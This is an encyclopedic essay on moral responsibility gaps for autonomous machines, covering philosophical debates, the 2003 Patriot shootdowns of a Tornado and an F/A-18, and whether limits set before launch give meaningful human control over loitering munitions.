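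Machines that operate where no one can intervene in time are often much simpler. The computer that lands a probe on Mars may have the probe's height and speed several minutes before anyone on Earth does, and it can fire the engines. It may therefore partly meet the conditions of knowledge and control, but it does not judge whether an action is right.

List also points out that premise 2 leaves out organisations as candidates for responsibility. Firms, armies and space agencies can have procedures for deciding what is permissible and for acting on the decision, and outsiders can challenge these organisations and demand reasons. He cites the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts found no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster.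 List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have avoided this gap.

An organisation is an especially useful candidate for responsibility when nobody can review a machine's actions, because it usually exists both before the machine's release and after the harm, and can keep the records that link the two. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be responsible or its legal representatives accept full responsibility for it.

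Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, replies that requiring moral AI would be too onerous, because it faces technical obstacles and there are other ways to check a system's quality. He also thinks an agreement to transfer responsibility plausibly fills a gap only when there are independent reasons to hold the group responsible. For example, an agreement could settle who pays for a crashed drone without showing that the company did anything wrong.

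### What people can foresee before release

Premises 3 and 4 depend on what the programmers and the commander could predict and control. But one can foresee a *kind* of outcome without foreseeing any *particular* one. Suppose the geologists' survey robot fails to detect one nest in a hundred, each failure is independent of the others, and it will encounter 300 nests over a season. The chance that it drives over at least one of them is

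*1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95*

The team can be almost certain that the machine will crush a nest, even though they cannot predict which one or on what day. Not knowing which nest therefore does not excuse them.

Matthias argues in a footnote that this kind of knowledge does not help to settle responsibility, because even if 97% of lifts run close to their best possible performance, that is no guarantee against errors. A failure rate does not show who is to blame for a particular failure, but people can also be responsible for *imposing a risk*. They can ask beforehand how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, who would suffer it and whether there is a safer way to do the job. A factory owner who knows that a chemical will poison about one worker in a thousand is responsible for exposing all the workers to it, whoever falls ill. List also thinks that unpredictability alone does not excuse manufacturers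 and operators.

In 2016 the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller rejected premise 1 by appealing to risk. Engineers build things to a tolerance, a level of reliability that is good enough for the purpose. A regulator who accepts too loose a tolerance is at fault, and so is a commander who uses a product in conditions it was not built for. If the product does not meet the tolerance, the manufacturer may be at fault. If none of this is true and the weapon still kills a civilian, perhaps nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller do not think this makes the weapon impermissible. They judge it by whether it distributes risk fairly, for example between the soldiers it protects and the civilians it endangers.

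Sparrow's machine attacks the soldiers deliberately, so the case does not look like a failure within a tolerance. But he has to decide how much moral weight "deliberately" has. If the machine is not a moral agent, its reasons for the attack resemble a fault in a guidance system, and the usual questions about tolerances apply. If it is a moral agent, it can be responsible for what it did, and premise 5 is false. Sparrow answers that machines may come to fall between the two, as children do. His argument depends on whether there really are such machines, and on whether their choices would absolve the people who released them. A dog has its own desires and chooses whom to bite, yet we blame an owner who lets a vicious dog loose.

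Johannes Himmelreich (2019) rejects premise 4, the claim that it is unfair to hold the commander responsible. He argues that she can control whether a weapon inflicts harm even if nobody directs it after launch. She decides whether to deploy it, and if she had not deployed it, the harm would not have happened.

Control of this sort is easy to have. A mother controlled whether her son would exist, but she is not responsible for a murder he commits at forty. The main difference between the mother and the commander is what the commander knows. If the commander knows how often the weapon hits the wrong people and in what conditions, she has both control and knowledge of the risk she is imposing. If she had no way of knowing that it might attack people who were surrendering, then according to Himmelreich's argument she had control over that attack but lacked the knowledge that blame normally requires.

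### Whether responsibility gaps exist at all

Daniel Tigard argued in 2020 that technology creates no responsibility gap. Besides punishing people, we hold them responsible by asking for explanations, protesting and demanding changes. Tigard thinks these practices are flexible enough to cover new kinds of machine and the people around them. If so, people may still be able to hold a machine responsible even if nobody can punish it, and the inference in premise 5 fails.

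*Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that this debate repeats an older one about the place of the *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment and gratitude, in a theory of responsibility. Sparrow's demand for a machine that can suffer seems natural if being responsible means being an appropriate target of resentment, but a less demanding standard is enough if it means owing others an explanation.

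In *Artificial agents* (2024), Herman Veluwenkamp and Frank Hindriks go further and reject the concept of a responsibility gap. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did but no human can be blamed for it, and they argue that this is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So blame cannot be both fitting and impossible.

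They think people see gaps where there are none because they overlook two possibilities. Sometimes nobody is to blame for a bad outcome because everyone has a good justification or excuse. In other cases someone is *indirectly* to blame, such as an engineer whose negligence led to a driverless car's crash. The first possibility challenges premise 1, and the second challenges premises 3 and 4. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to Sparrow's remark that a human would have faced a war crimes charge. If the machine is not a moral agent, they say, we should compare it to a young child, and we see no gap when a young child does harm.

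This argument succeeds against a gap as they define it, but a gap can also be a harm for which someone *ought* to be responsible although nobody is. That "ought" can apply to the time before the harm, when people could still arrange for someone to answer for it. Similarly, a theatre can lack a fire exit that it ought to have, without any contradiction. Sparrow's premise 1 is a demand of this kind. He wants armies not to use weapons that would leave nobody responsible, and they can comply by not deploying them.

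Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the practical problem remains even if the concept is removed. They replace the concept with the *control gap*, which exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is not a moral agent, should imitate. They measure the shortfall by the risk to others. A drunk driver has a control gap because she exposes people to an unacceptable risk, but a sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes does not, however bad the crash is. The people who design, build and regulate machines have a duty to close control gaps, for instance by safety engineering or by limiting where a machine may operate.

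When nobody can review a machine's actions in time, it is better to ask whether the machine is safe enough to operate alone in a given place, because people can answer that before they release it and without knowing whom they would blame. The question also distinguishes between Matthias's examples. The robot dog that injures a child may well have a control gap, but the lost rover probably does not, because it endangered nobody.

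Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, later proposed replacing the responsibility gap with two more precise concepts, *epistemic responsibility gaps*, which concern knowledge, and *control misalignments*. In earlier work he had distinguished between whether the right person is responsible for a harm and whether anyone can find out who that is.

### Agreeing to answer in advance

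Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that when nobody meets the usual conditions of responsibility for what autonomous machines do, a person who takes a high office should accept it. Her agreement may be all that connects her to the machines' actions. In exchange for the prestige of the office, she gives up part of her freedom to events she cannot predict. On this view, holding the commander responsible would be fair, contrary to premise 4, because she consented.

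The proposal works better for duties that one person can take over from another, such as paying compensation, than for blame. A mother can pay her son's fine, but she cannot become guilty of his theft by volunteering to take the blame. Likewise, if a commander chose a weapon carefully and used it properly, her earlier promise does not make the weapon's mistake her wrongdoing.

Maximilian Kiener rejected the proposal in 2022 and defended a more modest one. He assumed for the sake of argument that some AI systems do create responsibility gaps. He argued that a person may be unable to make herself blameworthy but can make herself *answerable* to the victims just by saying so, much as people can give permission. She can do this before the machine is released or after it has caused harm. Baum and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a person's role can make her answerable without her volunteering.

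When nobody can watch the machine, the value of such a commitment depends on what the person will be able to explain. A mission director can always say why she approved the release and which risks she accepted, but she may never learn why the machine made a particular turn. Unless she arranges for the machine to keep a record that survives, she will have promised the victims an explanation she cannot give.

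### When everyone knew that nobody could step in

"Responsibility" covers several things, and they need not all fail together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps:

- A *culpability gap* exists when no human can fairly be blamed for a harm.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists when people cannot explain to one another what a system did and what part they played in it.
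- A *public accountability gap* exists when public bodies cannot give citizens such an explanation.
- An *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who build and use a system are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or not able or motivated to fulfil it.

They criticise people who treat the problem as new and intractable, people who dismiss it, and people who think a technical or legal tool alone can solve it.

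If an organisation releases a machine whose actions nobody can review in time, and everyone involved knows this, the culpability gap mostly disappears. The lack of review excuses the operator on duty, but not the people who decided to release the machine without it. They are to blame if the risk they took was unreasonable, but not if it was reasonable and they prepared well, just as Matthias's technician was not to blame in the sandstorm.

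A culpability gap can still arise if many people each made a mistake too small to deserve much blame, as may happen in a badly run company. It can also arise if the machine causes a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen, which is more likely if it keeps learning after release. A team that allows this learning knows that the machine may come to behave in ways its tests did not show. That knowledge is a reason for caution, but it is too vague for the team to work out which harm to prevent. The team can reduce the problem by stopping the learning before release, as long as the machine can do its job without further learning.

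"Everyone involved" rarely includes everyone at risk. A space agency that loses a rover accepted the risk of losing its own property, but the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's case never accepted the risk they faced. The commander knew she could not call the weapon back, but that gives them no reason to put up with the danger and, if anything, strengthens their complaint against her.

Knowing in advance that review is impossible does not close either accountability gap. People still need to know afterwards what happened, and the conditions that prevented review may also have destroyed the evidence. A public body can at least publish the risks it accepted and the name of the person who accepted them before the release. The active responsibility gap matters most here, because the people who could prevent a harm have to do so before the machine leaves. If they know this, each of them knows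 when their last chance to act will be. But the engineers and the operators may still each assume that the other group has checked the machine.

John Danaher described another gap in 2016, which would remain even if philosophers settled all of these questions. A *retribution gap* exists when people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves to be punished. Strict liability can compensate the victims without satisfying this desire. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* focuses on the victims and gives attitudes such as resentment an important role in how they make sense of what happened to them. Danaher worries that people who want retribution may find a scapegoat, and the most likely one is whoever was closest to the machine when it failed, even if everyone knew beforehand that this person could do nothing.

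## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: a supervisor with about a minute

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people on board. The soldiers operating Patriot could have overruled it and prevented both launches, but it is doubtful how much control this gave them.

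A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, so she is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless she stops it, so she is "on the loop". *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, which the United States built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked on air defence for over 35 years, warned the Army about this in 1992.

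### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. on 23 March. (British documents say 22 March because it was still that date in London.) The pilot had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet.

Below him, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming at them. They queried the object with "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

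The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and the lack of an identification signal. The criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide and were so broad that a descending jet met them. British investigators thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado probably didn't respond because its IFF had lost power. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, and the airmen had no way of knowing that they needed to follow their instructions for flying with a broken IFF.

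The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler mode that every coalition aircraft used. Investigators counted this as a contributory factor, although a Tornado without power to its IFF might not have answered in Mode 1 either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a faulty IFF.

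The crew had about a minute, in which they could have called the neighbouring battery or waited. Investigators thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting might have killed the crew if the Tornado had been a missile, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, while teaching them little about spotting false alarms. A timely review was possible in principle, but almost all the information the crew had to review came from the system whose classification they needed to check.

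### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. A battery could then fire only after someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April the system falsely detected a ballistic missile, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference. To prepare for a launch, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was on a bombing run near Karbala, as CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported at the time.

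Commanders had added a human decision to make the system safer. The director had authority over the launch, but he didn't understand the system's state well enough to know what his decision would do.

### Why a veto may add nothing

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, either by acting on a wrong alert despite contrary evidence or by missing a problem because the machine gave no alert. Hawley thinks the Army left the 1991 Gulf War with unwarranted trust in Patriot's automatic mode. Vigilance is also hard to keep up. A general asked how to establish it when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

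These operators were doing what the Army had taught them, though the word "bias" can make it sound like a flaw in them. People can also trust machines too little. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with a machine's help. Participants who were bad at the task relied too little on a machine that was better at it.

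Even an operator without any bias may contribute nothing. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure her contribution using entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is already certain has an entropy of zero. For a weapon that classifies targets and an operator who has the last word, the formula is

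*Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)*

Here *Z* is the outcome (fire or hold), *Y* is the machine's classification, *H(Z)* is the uncertainty about the outcome, and *H(Z|Y)* is the uncertainty that remains once we know the classification. In the model, this remaining uncertainty must come from the human. The result is 1 if the outcome is independent of the classification and 0 if the classification completely determines it.

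Suppose a machine labels half of all objects hostile and half friendly. The operator can overrule any label, and she overrules both kinds equally often, in a share *q* of cases. Half of all cases then end in firing, so *H(Z)* is one bit, and

*Resp(Z) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)*

| Share of labels she overrules | Her contribution |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |
| none | 0 |

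The operator has a veto in every row. Douer and Meyer calculate that a rational operator's contribution falls close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good as she is at telling targets from non-targets, if both weigh mistakes the same way. Whether she is in the loop or on it can also make no difference, because in the model her contribution depends on whether her decision differs from the machine's, regardless of whether she has to press a button to carry it out.

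It can be reasonable never to overrule a machine. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory, where a sensor tells an operator that a milk tank is empty and he presses a button to flush it with detergent. Its figures imply that the factory's 30 tanks produce nearly 3,900 correct alerts a month and one false one. The operator's own guess about whether a tank is empty is right nine times in ten. If he thinks a tank is full when the alert comes, there is still a 99.8% chance that it is empty. An unnecessary inspection costs 750 shekels and a wrong flush about 5,040, so the expected cost is about 748 shekels if he inspects and about 11 if he flushes. His contribution is zero because he should always flush.

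Patriot was far less reliable. Hawley counts eleven engagements in the 2003 war, two of which brought down friendly aircraft. This count excludes any alerts on which crews held their fire, but two errors in eleven is still a much higher rate than one in 3,900. The dairy operator adds nothing because there is almost nothing to correct, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had an error to correct but lacked the information to do it.

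An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1, so a high score does not show good control. Douer and Meyer claim only that meaningful human control requires *some* causal contribution. The score is also an average over many cases, so an operator with a low score might still have been able to stop a particular shot. The model does not account for time. A one-minute limit would probably lower the operator's contribution further, because consulting anything other than the screen takes time.

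### Who took the blame

Douer and colleagues also asked five people at the dairy, each in a different job, about a case in which the operator trusted a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the man bore little responsibility, while the other four put most or all of it on him. Five people are too few to show a general pattern, but participants in the laboratory experiments also tended to hold another person more responsible than themselves in the same situation.

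The shift supervisor had a reasonable complaint, though. In the story, the absent supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and the operator could have called him. The calculation that gives the operator zero responsibility considers only flushing the tank or climbing up to look inside. A quick call might have been a worthwhile third option. The same question arises about the Patriot crew's radio link to the neighbouring battery, although the crew had only about a minute and believed a missile was coming at them.

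The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator can take the blame when a system fails, even if she had little control over it, protecting the system's makers and the organisation that uses it.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and had not been negligent. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told the British Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause. The Ministry of Defence lists eight contributory factors, and none of them is a failure by the crew to follow its training.

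The tactical director in the F/A-18 case fits Elish's description better. An Army board recommended formally reprimanding him because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and reflected hindsight bias, since the Patriot crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) quotes White's father, who took a similar view: "I personally do not hold these young men responsible."

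Clearing the operators leaves open who should answer for the deaths. The tracing condition points to those who chose the Patriot's broad criteria, those who sent a battery to war ahead of its communications equipment, and those who planned the Tornado's route home without allowing for where the batteries were. The British summary names none of them. The families also waited a long time for an explanation. The Tornado inquiry took twelve months, partly because the British had trouble getting American technical data in a usable format, as the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* records. The American military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18.

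### The case for speed

People could also have died if Patriot had been slower. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the system's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles hurt anyone in the coalition. Even Hawley, who distrusts the automatic mode, accepts that stopping a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to direct each step.

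The Defense Science Board objected to the use of a largely automatic protocol in this war. Such a protocol suits a heavy missile attack, but these batteries faced only nine missiles in 30 days, among some 41,000 coalition flights. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, there were millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a one-in-a-million error could be expected to occur. Mode 4 had also performed badly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it.

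A rule that made Patriot automatic against ballistic missiles and left all other targets to its operators might have saved the Tornado, if the crew that fired on it had also had more information. It would not have saved White, because the system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

### What changed, and what did not

The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was carrying out the recommendations. The Defense Science Board called for safe corridors for returning aircraft, better links between air defence systems, and more operator control over Patriot's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army asked Hawley's laboratory to study the human side of the failures. In 2017 Hawley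 still thought the Army had not fully grasped how much Patriot's surroundings differed from those the automatic mode was designed for.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that such changes were only tactical. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied failures involving four, including the Patriot and the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They found that over decades operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, a role that was minimal but impossibly complex. They conclude that this practice has created an unspoken norm that a reduced human role is acceptable, while diplomats still debate what the standard should be.

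Bode and Watts have stronger evidence for the change in the operators' role than for the norm. Four systems involved in disasters show how supervision can fail, but not how often it works. Governments never state the norm, so Bode and Watts have to infer it from what armies do, which may reflect cost or habit as much as a belief about what is proper. But the risk they describe is plausible. If negotiators treat existing air defence as an example of adequate control, the minute the Patriot crew had to judge the Tornado would meet the standard.

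Bode and Watts would require operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's decisions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three, since they had little training in false alarms, no view of the wider airspace, and a doctrine of trusting the system. Nadibaidze (2025) likewise warns against reducing human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval" in *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*, which comes from a later project led by Bode.

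Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use more decisive than control at earlier stages, such as research and development. The Tornado case only partly supports this view. The crew needed more control in that minute, but only other people could have given it to them, by loading the codes, narrowing the criteria and delivering the radios earlier. A weapon with no supervisor depends even more on what people do beforehand.

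## Weapons that attack after the link is gone, and permission given in advance

A Patriot crew had about a minute to stop a launch. Some weapons cannot be stopped once they are in the air, because no signal can reach them. People can control these weapons only through what they do before launch, and not everyone agrees that this is enough.

### Weapons that need no link

A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. A well-known early example is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries built to destroy air defence radars. Its crew programs a search area and launches it without knowing which radar it will hit, or whether it will find one. The Harpy searches the area for radar signals and dives at a radar whose signal matches its stored list. Crews normally fire anti-radiation missiles, such as the one the Patriot operators feared, at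 a radar they have already detected, but the Harpy can search for hours. Radar signals carry no information about who is standing next to the antenna.

Machines that select their own targets existed before the debate about them began. E-International Relations' *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021) explains that armies have had them for at least forty years, mainly for missile defence. They cause little controversy because they work within strict limits that they cannot change. The Harpy also has fixed limits, but it searches for targets instead of waiting for them.

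In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, in which Libyan government forces drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons had been set to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

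The panel described the programming but not what happened on any particular flight. Its use of the word "or" leaves open whether ordinary drones did the hunting. The Kargu-2, a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM, also has a manual mode, as KPBS (2021) reported. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted that the panel did not say whether anyone died. STM rejected the claim, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, though as the manufacturer it had an obvious reason to. Forces in Libya probably used the Kargu-2, but this evidence does not show that one of the drones picked out and attacked a person by itself.

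In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links that pilots use to steer drones. One answer is to let the drone finish the attack alone. Suppose a pilot picks out a truck, and the drone follows it for the last few hundred metres without a link. She chose the target, much as she would with a guided missile, although she can no longer call off the attack. If the link fails earlier and the drone searches for anything that looks like a truck, the drone selects the target. That makes it an autonomous weapon, even though the two attacks would look the same to a witness on the ground.

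Accounts from 2026 differ on how far this has gone. *When Machines Decide Who Dies* (Jaura, 2026) describes drones that keep moving towards their targets after losing contact with their operators. *AI weapons systems are already here* (Roth) says that Russian and Ukrainian troops are experimenting with fully autonomous weapons to overcome jamming. But The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb 'killer robots'* reported in November that AI-assisted drones in Ukraine had "remained under human control". All three accounts could be right if the experiments are rare, or if a pilot's earlier choice of target counts as control.

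Some of the evidence also comes from only one side. AInauten's *The three words that will decide whether robots can kill people*, a short summary of a news article, describes a drone attack on two propane tanks in an industrial city. It warns that the Ukrainian account relies on one side's analysis of wreckage and is hard to verify independently. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a camera and a processor capable of recognising targets, but it may not show whether the drone used them to choose this target or a pilot had already chosen it.

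*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) says it would be difficult to name any fully autonomous weapon that an army has deployed successfully. Whether that is true depends on what "fully" means. A Harpy or a Patriot in automatic mode meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but neither can take on a whole mission and work out how to accomplish it.

### A human decision for each attack

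Many critics of these weapons hold that a person must judge each attack close to the time it happens. Asaro considered an international ban in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) and argued that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined "its moral and legal legitimacy in each and every case". Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate* (2014) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The organisation later demanded control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations", and Article 36 took the same position. Goose, writing for Human Rights Watch in *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons*, said that humans must control "targeting and kill decisions".

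The practical reason for this requirement is that the relevant facts can change quickly. Whether someone is a lawful target may depend on what he is doing at that moment, and whether an attack would kill too many civilians depends on who is nearby. A commander who approved the attack yesterday did not know either of these things. There is also a moral argument, which would apply even if the machine never made a mistake, that nobody should be killed unless another person has judged the killing justified.

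Wood replies that requiring direct control over individual attacks would ban far more than most people want. Anti-missile systems, active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a tank, and some defences against cyberattacks often have to work without a human in or on the loop. The requirement could even rule out weapons with no autonomy. If a shell scatters many small warheads over an area and each counts as an attack, nobody can judge the circumstances of each one. Wood adds that an "attack" in international law can be a larger combined operation rather than a single strike.

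Supporters of the requirement can accept this last point and still ask how large an attack may be. One decision can reasonably cover a salvo of shells that lands within a minute, but it is much less clear that it can cover everything a weapon hits over three days.

They can also avoid the objection about missile defence by narrowing the ban to weapons that target people. The ICRC took this position in 2021 and renewed the call in December in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). Such a ban would still allow a system that shoots down rockets, and probably the Harpy, although a Harpy can kill a radar's crew.

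### Limits as a form of control

Wood proposes that people can control a weapon by limiting what it can do. He borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the *policy loop*, in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks meaningful human control requires people in the policy loop, but not necessarily in the firing loop.

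Some of the limits are physical. A weapon carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. A weapon without a visible-light camera cannot select people by skin colour. Users can add their own limits by choosing the place and time of the attack, switching sensors on or off, setting the confidence level required before the system fires, and loading a list of markings that identify what it must not strike.

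Wood's main example is a weapon that hunts tanks with radar, microphones and sensors that detect vibrations in the ground. It can reliably distinguish a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. Wood does not think this flaw rules the weapon out. A commander who knows about it can make the weapon less likely to encounter such vehicles by keeping it away from farmland and building sites, or by using it at night, when enemy tanks may be out but farmers are probably asleep.

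| Limit set before release | In the tank example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Place | No farmland or building sites | A bulldozer drives in after launch |
| Time | Night only, then the weapon shuts down | A farmer is working late |
| Weapons and range | Enough explosive for one vehicle, a short range | Someone is standing beside that vehicle |
| Target type | Heavy, loud and tank-shaped on radar | The tank's crew is trying to surrender |

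Wood also recommends requiring several sensors to agree before the weapon fires. How much this helps depends on whether the sensors make different mistakes. Suppose each of the three sensors mistakes a car for a tank one time in ten, and their errors are independent. All three will be wrong about a car only one time in a thousand (0.1³). But a bulldozer is large, loud and heavy, like a tank. If it passes each sensor's test nine times in ten, it passes all three about 73% of the time (0.9³). Adding a camera would help more than adding another microphone because a bulldozer doesn't look like a tank, though fog or smoke can block the camera's view.

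The surrendering crew is a harder case for Wood. Limits of place and time keep a weapon away from people it ought not to hit, but they cannot protect soldiers who surrender, because those soldiers are usually where the enemy is. Sparrow's imagined weapon detected that its victims were surrendering and attacked anyway, while the tank hunter would have no means of detecting a surrender. Wood could reply that artillery shells cannot detect one either, but a shell lands soon after someone decides to fire it, so a crew has little time to surrender in between.

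One reason to treat weapons against people differently from weapons against objects such as tanks is that a person's status can change after a commander authorizes an attack. Whether he is a lawful target can depend on whether he is fighting, wounded or surrendering. A tank is also much easier to describe in advance than everyone who has stopped fighting.

### What a time limit buys

When nobody can update a weapon after launch, the information it relies on gets older with every hour of flight. The following illustration uses an invented rate to show how quickly this matters. Suppose that circumstances relevant to the attack change on average 0.01 times an hour, or once every hundred hours. A change might be a ceasefire, or a column of refugees entering the area. If changes happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in *T* hours is

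*1 − e^(−0.01T)*

| Hours since the last check | Chance that something relevant has changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 24 | 21% |
| 72 | 51% |

When a weapon operates without a link, its time limit affects how much the commander can know about the circumstances in which it may attack. The commander's information about the area will probably still be accurate when the weapon shuts down after six hours, but if the same weapon has a limit of 72 hours, that information is slightly more likely than not to be out of date by the end.

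She can also work out the time limit from the risk she will accept. If she accepts at most a 5% chance of a relevant change, she can allow about five hours from her last reliable information, not from the launch. If her photographs of the area were already twelve hours old at launch, a six-hour flight would end eighteen hours after they were taken, when the chance of a change would be 16%. If twice the area means twice as many changes, she must halve the time to keep the risk the same.

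Real wars are less regular than this. An army's retreat may bring refugees, surrendering soldiers and a new front line all at once, and a commander will rarely know the rate of change precisely. A shorter time limit still reduces the risk, even if she cannot say by how much. Wood assumes that a weapon programmed to deactivate after an hour will do so unless it malfunctions, so someone has to test the timer.

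### Extending a will or handing it over

Wood judges a machine by whether it extends its user's will. He thinks talk of machines "deciding who lives and dies" is a mistake, because machines have no will and only carry out processes. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a map square and releases a weapon that can do this, each vehicle it hits is a result of what the soldier wanted. If it hits a bulldozer instead, Wood still considers the weapon to be under meaningful human control, because the soldier knew this could happen and took precautions.

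He compares this to a soldier throwing a grenade into a building that enemies are shooting from, knowing that civilians might be inside. As with Wood's thermostat, the soldier controls the tool but not all the effects of using it.

This argument depends on the user's competence. A machine extends a person's will only if she can roughly foresee what it will do and knows how to narrow the range of outcomes. A commander who has never heard about the problem with bulldozers does not meet this standard. Wood also excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, since users could not know what the weapons had learned.

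Wood contrasts these *will-extending* systems with *will-offloading* ones, in which people hand over their judgement to a machine. His main example is software that recommends targets but does not attack them. A human makes every final choice, but the software has already framed the decision by the time she sees it. If she trusts the software more than herself, she may approve its recommendations without judging them. Roth describes an Israeli system called Lavender that used phone data to pick out suspected Hamas members in Gaza. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

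A weapon that attacks without human supervision can be under better human control than one that needs a person's approval for each attack. A commander who spends a week choosing the area, the hours and the target type has made more of the decision than an officer who approves dozens of names a day. Roth uses the officer's case to argue for real human review, and Wood could agree with him about what went wrong there.

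However, the distinction depends more on how people use a machine than on what kind of machine it is. Wood acknowledges that good design and training can stop recommendation software from replacing its user's judgement. Conversely, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has handed over her judgement just as much as the officer with his stack of names if she accepted the manufacturer's default target list and a staff officer's suggested area without examining either, even though she had time to do so before launch.

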